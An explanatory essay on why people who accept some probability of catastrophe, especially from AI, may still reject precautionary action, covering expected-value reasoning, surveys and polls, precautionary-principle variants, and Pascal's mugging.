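# Why people who accept a nonzero probability of catastrophe still reject precautionary action

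## What it means to accept a risk and decline to act on it

A precautionary action is a step that someone takes, at some sacrifice, to lower the chance or the harm of a catastrophe before anyone knows whether the catastrophe would occur. For example, governments reinforce dams, stockpile vaccines and search the sky for asteroids, and households buy insurance. Much of the recent argument about precaution concerns artificial intelligence, with proposals ranging from safety standards for AI companies to a halt in development.

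Many people who oppose precautionary action accept that the catastrophe could happen, and some state a probability that it will happen within a set period.

Accepting a nonzero probability of catastrophe does not by itself commit a person to precautionary action. Anyone who gets into a car accepts some chance of dying in it, but hardly anyone wears a helmet. What to do about a risk depends on how much the available action would lower it, how bad the outcome would be, and what drawbacks the action has. Two people who agree on the probability can disagree about all of these. Declining to act can therefore be consistent with accepting the risk, though it can look like a contradiction to those who want to act, and occasionally it is one.

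### A dam and its repair

The usual way to combine these quantities is expected value: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Write p for the baseline risk, the probability of the catastrophe if nobody takes the action in question, and q for the probability if somebody does. Write L for the loss and C for the cost of acting. Doing nothing carries an expected loss of p × L. Acting costs C for certain and leaves an expected loss of q × L. So acting is the better choice when

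(p − q) × L > C

The difference p − q is the risk reduction. In words: act if risk reduction times loss exceeds cost.

Suppose a dam has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in any given year, and a failure would kill 10,000 people. To weigh those deaths against the cost of repairs, an official needs a common unit, usually the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a government will spend to prevent one expected death. It puts a price on small reductions in risk rather than on a known person's life. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they spend $10 million and prevent one death on average. The American figure is also about $10 million. If we assume $5 million per life for the dam, the loss from a failure would be $50 billion.

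An engineer now offers a repair that halves the annual chance of failure, a reduction of 1 in 2,000. The repair would prevent five expected deaths a year, a benefit of $25 million at $5 million per life. It is therefore worth buying at $10 million a year but not at $40 million. An official who rejects it at $40 million knowingly leaves 10,000 people living under a dam that may fail, but has made no mistake in reasoning. With the American figure of $10 million per life, the benefit doubles to $50 million and even the more expensive repair is worth buying, so people who disagree about whether a repair costs too much may really disagree about how much a life is worth.

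Here is how somebody might grant that the dam can fail and still refuse the repair that the engineer prices at $10 million:

| What the official believes | Expected yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figures as given | $25 million | $10 million | Yes |
| A 1-in-1,000 chance is too small to count | $0 | $10 million | No |
| The true chance is 1 in 10,000 | $2.5 million | $10 million | No |
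| The repair removes a tenth of the risk, not half | $5 million | $10 million | No |
| Lost power and irrigation bring the full cost to $40 million | $25 million | $40 million | No |

An official who treats 1 in 1,000 as zero, without finding fault in the engineer's estimate, is rejecting the arithmetic itself, and that needs a separate defence. The other refusals in the table are disputes about an input to the arithmetic, so evidence could in principle settle them. At $10 million, the repair is worth buying unless the baseline risk falls below 1 in 2,500 or the repair removes less than a fifth of the risk, so an official who merely feels unsure about the numbers has not yet given a reason to refuse.

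The table leaves out an official who agrees that the chance is 1 in 1,000, that it counts, that the repair would halve it and that $10 million is the whole cost, but still does not sign. This official may be swayed by the fact that the dam has never failed, or that the deaths would fall in a successor's term. Only this refusal fails the test outright. It is hard for others to detect, because someone who declined for no reason can usually find one afterwards.

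The example also separates the baseline risk from how much an action would reduce it, a distinction that public argument tends to blur. If a dam has a 1-in-10 chance of failing and no repair can improve those odds, nobody has a reason to buy a repair, though there may be a reason to move the town. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 and a $100 bolt would eliminate it, the bolt is clearly worth buying. Baseline risk alone doesn't settle either case, yet most surveys about catastrophe ask for something close to it, and readers then draw conclusions about policy from the answers.

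### What AI researchers said in 2023

The most relevant surveys concern AI and mostly ask about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. The best-known is now dated, since it records opinion in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. The extinction question had three wordings, which were given to different respondents. The median answer was 5% for two wordings and 10% for the one about humans failing to control advanced AI. The means were much higher, between 14% and 19%, because a minority gave very large numbers.

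Seventy per cent of respondents thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did. Just over half called the alignment problem very important or among the most important problems in the field. This is roughly the problem that an advanced AI may do exactly what its makers ask for but not what they want. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, which is a small example of accepting a risk without favoring action on it.

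Respondents agreed on more research, which requires little sacrifice, but they were divided on slowing AI progress, which would require much more. Grace and colleagues asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future, and 34.7% chose slower, 26.9% the current speed and 38.4% faster. Respondents were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which rules out the objection that if one company slows down, another will take the lead.

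On a broader question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, 57.8% of researchers gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. If 65.3% did not prefer a slower pace, then at least roughly 23% must have held both views, assuming the people who answered each question were alike. However, respondents were naming the pace that would make them feel optimistic, which is different from supporting a law.

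The 5% is also hard to read as a baseline risk, because the question about "future AI advances" did not tell respondents whether to assume any precautions. A researcher who expects governments to step in might answer 5% but think the risk would be 20% if they did not. Because that researcher's estimate already assumes government action, it would be a poor argument against such action.

Critics also objected to how the survey framed its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, said he had declined to take part because many questions took the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and some required respondents to assume that machines better than humans at everything will exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because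 the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is worth knowing whether most researchers regard existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. The framing is a reason to distrust the exact figure, but a weaker reason to think that researchers privately put the chance at zero.

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking for probabilities at all, on the ground that it hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Their own survey, which 4,260 AI researchers answered in the summer of 2024, asked for the one thing that most worried them. Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, against 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. Some 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. O’Donovan and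 colleagues offer this as a corrective, but it does not contradict a median of 5%. A person can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about misinformation, which is happening already. (Few of those invited answered either survey: about 15% in 2023 and 8% in 2024.)

In a much smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements. Of these experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Experts who wanted AI scientists that outperform humans built soon tended to agree that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI (3.4 on a five-point scale), while those who would never build them disagreed (1.8). At least part of the opposition to delay therefore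 seems to come from disagreement about one input to the decision, namely whether an easy remedy will be available when things go wrong.

### Stated probabilities that are not small

A median of 5% is fifty times the dam's yearly figure, although it covers an open-ended period rather than a single year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several far higher estimates from prominent people. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, put the chance that AI turns out catastrophic at 20%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10–25%. Someone who accepts probabilities this high cannot reject precaution on the grounds that the risk is negligible.

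Amodei's company builds the systems in question, but by the dam test this need not be inconsistent with accepting the risk. The test depends on how much a single company would lower the risk by stopping, which may be hardly at all if its rivals would carry on. A slowdown that binds everyone is a different action and would lower the risk by a different amount. In September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* reported that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for slowing the development of advanced AI.

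In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with a range of 5% to 95%. Most of them had chosen their work because they think the danger is real, so the median doesn't represent expert opinion in general. They were also asked where more resources should go. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), they leaned very slightly against giving further resources to the threat of AI systems seizing power on their own (−0.14), and clearly in favour of more work on people using AI to seize power (+0.78). Only 15% put technical safety research among the three areas most in need of significantly more money or staff. Because the question was about additional resources, respondents could consider a risk large and still prefer to fund other work if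 that risk already got most of the community's attention.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, come closer to measuring baseline risk. They asked the audience at a Harvard book talk how likely AI is to cause extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The share who agreed that the risk should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, rose from 93% to 96%.

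The audience had come to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker, Soares, is one of its two authors, so the levels are weak evidence about anyone else. The pattern within the sample is still useful. Before the talk, 43% had put the risk below 40%, yet nearly everyone agreed it should be a priority. People can agree with that without thinking the risk is high or committing to give anything up. In an earlier national poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence, as did about 40% of respondents in a Harvard undergraduate survey.

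### Polls of the public in 2026

Support among the general public falls as the proposed step gets more restrictive. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from late September, found that 91% of Americans called guardrails for AI important and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slow development. Asked about pace, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Earlier that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a similar preference for slowing AI rather than stopping it.

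People can also support a precaution without being very concerned about the catastrophe. Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were, not how probable they thought a catastrophe was. While 86% backed the standards, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. At least 13% therefore backed the standards without much concern about this, possibly because they had other harms in mind (52% worried more about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents doing it).

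As one would expect, people who perceive more danger favor precaution more strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed pairs of invented regulatory proposals to 14,239 people in seven countries. Proposals that put safety ahead of innovation had a 12-point advantage, and the preference for them was stronger among people who saw AI as risky. But the study measured perceived risk on a scale without probabilities, so it cannot show how large a chance of harm it takes to change someone's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) does give probabilities. Its median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. However, the published results cover when a government will restrict an AI release, not whether one should.

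A few polls have asked the same people about the risk of AI catastrophe and about a pause. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults whether they supported a pause on some AI research and how likely they thought extinction was within 10 and 50 years. The newest example, a *Politico* poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September 2026, described levels of risk in words instead of asking about likelihood over fixed periods. According to The Express Tribune, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 20% who saw a significant risk and 17% who thought it almost certain. In the same poll, 48% wanted development paused, 31% wanted it to continue because of its benefits, and the rest chose neither. So at least 15% of respondents saw a moderate risk or worse and did not choose a pause. The gap was about the same size among people who voted for Kamala Harris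 in 2024 (70% saw at least a moderate risk and 58% wanted a pause) and among Donald Trump's voters (60% and 44%).

The *Politico* results don't include any estimate of how far respondents think a pause would reduce the risk. Without one, we can't tell whether a voter who fears extinction and opposes a pause is like the official who sensibly turned down the $40 million repair or the one who turned down the $10 million repair for no reason.

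The gap is widest in a poll that asked about priorities instead of policies. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes an early summer poll of 3,008 registered American voters. Of these, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, which is more than nine in ten of those who expect extinction. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see the effects of AI in their own lives. That may well be right, but voters might also leave AI out because they put prices and health care first and think no candidate can do much about AI. Those voters might still support a pause.

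## The case that a small probability is enough to require action

A 1% chance of dying within ten years is a large risk by the standards that governments already apply to roads and pollution. Some people who favor precaution conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify spending far more on preventing catastrophes, without any new ethical principles. Others want a different rule, under which a serious enough threat calls for action before anyone can do that analysis.

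### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, apply the dam test to the whole United States. They argue that the government should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they use the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if it stays constant. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

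Their programme includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network to search wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control measures and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's chance of dying would fall by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that would prevent 181,500 expected deaths, at about $2.2 million each.

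The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $11.8 million, with a low estimate of $7 million. Shulman and Thornley use the low estimate. They also assume that the government pays the full cost up front and gets the whole benefit ten years later, and they discount that benefit by 7% a year. The discounted benefit is still $646 billion. With the figures they find more reasonable, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

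The argument depends on the programme reducing the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley support with a thought experiment instead of a model. They imagine an enormous number of worlds like ours that differ in whatever we are unsure about. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000 of these worlds, which they call a low bar.

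The programme's break-even point is fairly low. On the cautious figures, it would only have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 1,600. Someone who accepts a 1% risk for the decade can therefore reject it on cost-benefit grounds only if they think it would remove less than about a sixteenth of that risk. At a baseline risk of 0.1%, though, the programme would have to remove more than 60% of it. The twentyfold return also requires a larger reduction of 0.5 percentage points, over a quarter of the total assumed risk, which is a lot to expect from one country's spending over ten years.

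The budget is weakest on AI, which accounts for more than half of the assumed risk but gets at most $10 billion, while defenses against pandemics get about $300 billion. If the AI spending didn't reduce risk, the rest of the programme would have to cut the risk from pandemics and nuclear war by about an eighth to lower total risk by 0.1 percentage points.

Shulman and Thornley also make an argument about pandemics that requires no forecast of an unprecedented event, so it applies even if an official distrusts every estimate of extinction risk. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so it would be worth paying up to $32 billion a year to lower the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the measures would have to prevent one in five.

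None of this shows that a pause in AI development would pass the same test. The programme funds research and equipment, and Shulman and Thornley themselves warn that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive people of cures and better products.

### Why they leave out future generations

Longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, often argue that extinction would also prevent all later generations from living. If those lives count, the loss is far greater than 8 billion deaths. Suppose the future could hold a trillion people. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save 1,000 expected lives. Lowering it by 0.1 percentage points would save a billion expected lives. If each life is valued at $10 million, that would justify spending $10 quadrillion, many times what the world produces in a year.

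Shulman and Thornley object that the argument justifies too much. A government that followed it could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, and could build sealed colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilization. To afford this, it would raise taxes and cut Social Security and medical care. Most citizens would withdraw their support, so no democracy could sustain the policy. Many people also reject the premise that extinction is uniquely bad. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, only 23% of respondents judged it uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, though the share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted them to consider long-term consequences.

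They also think a democracy loses little by setting the argument aside, because the best ways to prevent extinction already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and further spending achieves less and less. In their illustration, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and an outbreak of that size has a 10% chance of ending in existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and an early-warning network would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the overall risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would cut it by only another 0.25.

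Shelters that would help a few survivors rebuild are an exception, since they would save few people alive today. Shulman and Thornley propose that the government spend on these shelters whatever citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

Rejecting longtermism therefore doesn't defeat the cost-benefit case, which holds even on a person-affecting view that counts only the interests of people who exist now. About 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive. On the cautious figures, those life-years are worth about $517 billion, which is more than the programme's cost.

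### Versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting on a threat before the evidence is conclusive. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) finds a precursor in 1970s German environmental policy and ranks the later versions from weak to strong.

Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures. Sunstein calls the weak versions a truism, but a useful one because some people do demand certainty. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step against global warming until we are sure it is a problem.

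The strong version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists endorsed it in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin, without limiting it to serious or irreversible harm. The legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguishes two forms. One requires an activity that might do substantial harm to use the best available safety technology, and the stricter one prohibits the activity. Under either form, the activity's backers can avoid the restriction by showing that the activity poses no appreciable risk. Sunstein rejects the strong version because precautions create risks of their own, so the principle would forbid them too.

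Sunstein has since defended narrower versions of the precautionary principle. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) compares precaution against irreversible harm to buying an option. When regulators don't know how large or how likely the harm is, they pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) supports special precautions against worst-case scenarios that could be catastrophic. One reason is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, and another is that politicians delay when a precaution's costs are immediate and its benefits come much later.

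The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed the most carefully limited version, also in 2006. Sunstein explains it in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* with Gardiner's own example. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody can assign probabilities to these outcomes. Gardiner would choose B under the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He applies the rule only when there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the people choosing care little about what they give up by taking the safer option. He takes these three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls. The threat must also be realistic.

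These versions make very different demands on someone who accepts a 1% risk of catastrophe:

| Version | What it requires at a 1% risk |
|---|---|
| Weak (Rio) | Take precautions that are worth their cost; doubt about the harm is no excuse |
| Strong (Wingspread, Stewart's prohibition) | Stop the activity until its backers show that the risk is much lower than 1% |
| Irreversible harm (Sunstein) | Pay to keep the ability to prevent the harm later |
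| Catastrophic harm (Sunstein) | Take special precautions against the worst case, even if the benefits are far off |
| Maximin under conditions (Gardiner) | Nothing, if the 1% is reliable; if it is a guess, avoid the worst case, provided that little is lost by doing so |

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects to ranking such rules at all. Its example is navigation, where several precautions together fit people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does, and nobody can order them from weak to strong. The table is still useful for sorting refusals, because someone can turn down an expensive precaution under the weak version but almost never under the strong one.

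Gardiner's rule has little force for someone who trusts their 1% estimate of extinction, because that person has a probability and can do the same arithmetic as in the dam example. But a researcher who writes 1% in a survey may mean only that extinction is unlikely and hard to rule out. In that case the rule's first condition, the lack of a reliable probability, is met. It is then harder to show that precaution would mean giving up little, which the rule also requires. Gardiner thought climate policy met this condition because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. Sunstein disagrees, expecting far higher energy prices and more poverty, and adds that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in health and wealth. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, however, describes AI as a prime example of a technology that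 calls for maximin.

Some people would give a range for the probability, perhaps 1% to 10%, instead of a single number. Sunstein suggests checking whether the decision is the same across the whole range. A regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion is worth adopting even at the low end. Similarly, if Shulman and Thornley's programme removes a tenth of the risk, it passes their cautious test at 1% and at every higher probability, so someone with this range doesn't need to settle on a number.

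People can also give extra weight to worse outcomes when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this risk avoidance from pessimism about unclear probabilities. An official who gave a dam failure double weight would value the repair at $50 million a year instead of $25 million, and so would buy it at $40 million. But giving extra weight is a choice about values, and an official who weighs outcomes strictly by their probability has made no mistake.

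People can reject the precautionary principle without doing less about catastrophes. In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) considers the principle theoretically unjustified and too vague to guide decisions on extreme risks, and prefers cost-benefit analysis. But Phillips-Robins also says American agencies should not ignore a risk merely because it falls below an arbitrary threshold. Under the paper's proposals, agencies would have to explain their decision in words as well as numbers when an estimate relies on a very low probability of a very large loss.

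### Who has to prove what

If everyone agrees that an activity has a 1% chance of killing most of humanity, critics can't show that it will cause a catastrophe, because it probably won't. Its backers can't show that it is safe either, because few people would call that risk safe. Whether the activity continues then depends on which side has the burden of proof.

Those who want AI developers to prove safety often point to medicines. According to *Shifting the burden of proof*, American drug companies must do the research, report the risks and wait for approval before selling a new drug, so the regulator doesn't rely on auditors to discover whether it is dangerous. *Affirmative safety* (2024) extends the comparison to other high-risk industries, where developers must show that their activities keep risks within acceptable limits. Putting the burden on developers is also practical because whoever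 proposes an activity is best placed to produce evidence about it, a point Sunstein credits to the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener. Wiener also warns that shifting the burden can lead to overregulation.

The comparison is weaker for AI because drug regulators know what a convincing trial looks like. Nobody has agreed on what would show that a system far more capable than people is safe, so a demand for proof could amount to a ban. Some people want a ban. The superintelligence statement, which *The perpetual technological cage* reproduces, calls for a prohibition on AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. The field is far from that consensus, since its median researcher puts the probability of extinction at 5%.

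A compromise is to divide the burden of proof. Critics first have to show that a kind of technology could plausibly cause a catastrophe, and then each developer has to show that its own system won't. This still leaves open how much risk is acceptable. A system with a 1% risk would be allowed under a 2% limit but not under a 0.1% limit. The right limit depends on which mistake is worse. Stopping a harmless technology forfeits its benefits for as long as the delay lasts, while permitting a lethal one can be irreversible. That favors making developers prove safety if the delay is short, but less so if it lasts for decades and the technology would have saved many lives.

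Governments can also change what victims have to prove after they are harmed. In its summary of a model bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, proposes strict liability for developers of the most capable AI. Victims would not have to prove negligence, because the companies hold the evidence about their design and safety choices. Someone who accepts a 1% risk could support this without wanting to stop AI development, and liability would give companies a reason to prevent harms they might have to pay for. It is much less useful against extinction, because no victims would survive to bring a claim.

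## Ignoring very small probabilities

An official who treats a dam's 1-in-1,000 chance of failure as zero will not consider what the repair costs. This is clearly a mistake by the expected-value test, but philosophers have a good reason to look for a rule that allows people to ignore very small probabilities. Without one, a liar can persuade someone who maximises expected value to hand over a wallet by claiming that enough is at stake, because even a tiny chance that the claim is true would outweigh the loss.

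### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for numbers too large to write out. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

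The threat is almost certainly empty, but Yudkowsky points out that its probability need not fall as fast as the number of victims grows. In formal versions of Occam's razor, a hypothesis loses probability as its shortest full description gets longer, and 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to describe. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, the expected number of deaths would still be roughly 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky would not pay, but he worried that an AI built to follow the calculation strictly would have no instinct to override the result.

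In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) replaces the threat with a promise and uses more manageable numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to return the next day with more money. Pascal gives him perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance of returning with 100 livres, but a much lower chance of returning with 20,000, because he doubts that the man has that much. So far the probability falls as the promise grows, and Pascal has no reason to hand over his wallet.

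Then the mugger claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange:

1,000 quadrillion days ÷ 10 quadrillion = 100 expected days, for the price of one

Pascal gives the mugger his wallet. His utility is unbounded, so there is no limit to how good an outcome can be for him, and he considers twice as many happy days twice as good, however many he already has. The mugger can therefore always promise enough to persuade him, unless the probability Pascal assigns to the mugger keeping the promise falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows.

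Pascal could say that the probability is exactly zero. But Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that under the standard rule for updating beliefs, no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Pascal would have to go on disbelieving the mugger even after visiting the Seventh Dimension, where the mugger claims to live. He could also say that paying is just as likely to lose him happy days as to gain them. But the two chances would have to cancel exactly, because at these stakes even the slightest difference would determine whether he should pay.

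A tiny probability of a huge payoff can dominate an expected-value calculation even when no magic is involved. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares a malaria charity that would certainly save 1,000 lives with research into a mythical substance. The research has a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of leading to a billion billion billion happy lives. It will almost certainly achieve nothing, but its expected value is a billion lives, a million times that of the malaria charity.

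### Two ways to keep the wallet

One solution is to limit how much value any outcome can have. Suppose extra happy days lose value for Pascal so quickly that no number of them is worth more than a million ordinary days. The mugger's best possible promise then has an expected value of a ten-billionth of a day, so Pascal keeps his money.

Bounded utility has odd results near the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe two bets on a coin toss. Heads brings 10 billion years of happy life in the first bet and 10^80 years in the second. Tails brings an hour of misery in the first and an hour and one second in the second. If 10 billion years is close to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years. A ceiling on the value of the whole world is stranger still, because if enough happy people lived in remote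 galaxies long ago, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty could add almost no value.

The other way out is small-probability discounting, the rule of treating probabilities below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in 1714 in response to his own puzzle, the St Petersburg game. A casino flips a coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each successive payout is twice as large and half as likely, so each adds $1 to the expected payout. Since the game has no maximum length, the expected payout is infinite, and someone who maximises expected winnings should pay any price to play. A player who paid $1 million would get the money back only if the first 19 flips all landed tails, a chance of about 1 in 524,000.

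Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, uses this game and the mugging to make the modern case for discounting. In both, people who maximise expected utility very probably end up poor and close to death, even though they could have declined. Monton concludes that we should not maximise expected utility, and should discount very small probabilities to zero whatever the utilities attached to them.

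The usual reply is that maximizing expected value gives better results in the long run. This holds for an insurer with thousands of customers, but not when the good outcome is so improbable that no realistic number of attempts would make it likely. Kosonen imagines Satan offering humanity 20 million gambles, one every fifty years, each with a tiny chance of paradise and fifty years of agony otherwise. Each gamble has a positive expected value, but refusing them all would almost certainly turn out better, even in the long run.

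People who discount still have to choose a threshold. Kosonen collects several:

- The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man dies on a given day, which reasonable people usually ignore.
- Condorcet, the French mathematician, chose 1 in 144,768. This is the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day, and Condorcet thought it would keep nobody awake.
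- Monton treats 50 tails in a row as something that will not happen, and settles on about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The St Petersburg game is then worth about $50.

Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times Monton's. Monton considers the choice of threshold subjective within reason, so a threshold of one half would be irrational. The philosopher Nicholas Smith holds that people may ignore tiny probabilities but don't have to.

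### Why the threshold depends on how you divide events

Suppose a catastrophe has a 1-in-100 chance of happening this century, and the risk is constant. The chance that it happens in any particular minute is about 1 in 5.2 billion. Someone who ignores every chance below 1 in a million, and considers each minute separately, would ignore the catastrophe in all of the century's 52.6 million minutes, and therefore altogether. Someone who accepts the same facts and uses the same threshold, but considers the century as a whole, would take the catastrophe fully into account.

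Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses the difficulty as "partition sensitivity". Kosonen looks for a natural way to divide outcomes and doesn't find one. Grouping outcomes by how good or bad they are would still give every date of extinction its own tiny probability, because extinction on 15 February is very slightly different in value from extinction on 16 February.

Monton and Smith reply that people should judge similar choices together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay that defends discounting, applies this to seat belts. A 500-mile drive carries about a 1-in-a-million chance of death, so a single mile carries about 1 in 500 million. A driver who judged each mile separately might never buckle up. But the lifetime chance of dying in a crash is about 1 in 100, and that is the figure that matters when deciding whether to make a habit of wearing a seat belt.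 This advice is sensible but leaves open which choices are similar enough to count together.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a neater fix, tail discounting, although they don't endorse it. It involves ranking the possible outcomes from worst to best, then ignoring a portion at each end whose total probability equals the threshold, except to break ties. Dividing the outcomes more finely no longer matters, because it doesn't change their order. The mugger's prize is in the ignored portion at the top, so Pascal doesn't hand over his wallet.

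Tail discounting gives less support for dismissing extinction. Kosonen argues that extinction probably isn't at either end of a ranking of outcomes from worst to best, because there is an appreciable chance of a worse future, such as one full of suffering, and of a better one. Tail discounting then counts extinction in full, even if its probability is below the threshold.

### Cycles and money pumps

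According to Cibinel (2023), any exact procedure for discounting very small probabilities leads either to the same extreme verdicts that discounting was supposed to prevent or to circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't solve this problem.

Tail discounting can still require extreme sacrifices for tiny increases in the probability of a good outcome. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of a wonderful future, and you can raise that chance by one in a trillion by giving up everything you own. Neither outcome is improbable enough to ignore, so under tail discounting you should give up everything if the future would be wonderful enough. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nearly every real decision involving a tiny chance of making a large difference has this form. A voter's candidate, for example, already has a middling chance of winning, and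 the vote raises it very slightly. Bounded utility doesn't reliably avoid this result either.

The obvious response is to ignore small differences in probability as well, but this leads to circular preferences. Suppose you ignore any difference below 1 in a million, and you have a 50% chance of a wonderful future. Someone offers you one extra happy day if you let that chance fall by 1 in 2 million. You accept because you ignore the drop. After a million such trades, you have a million extra happy days, about 2,700 years, and no chance of the wonderful future. Although each trade looked like an improvement, you would gladly give up all those days to get your original 50% chance back.

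*Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes keeping a running total of the drops and counting them once their sum exceeds the threshold. This avoids the trap, but two people with identical options may have to choose differently because one of them got there through earlier trades.

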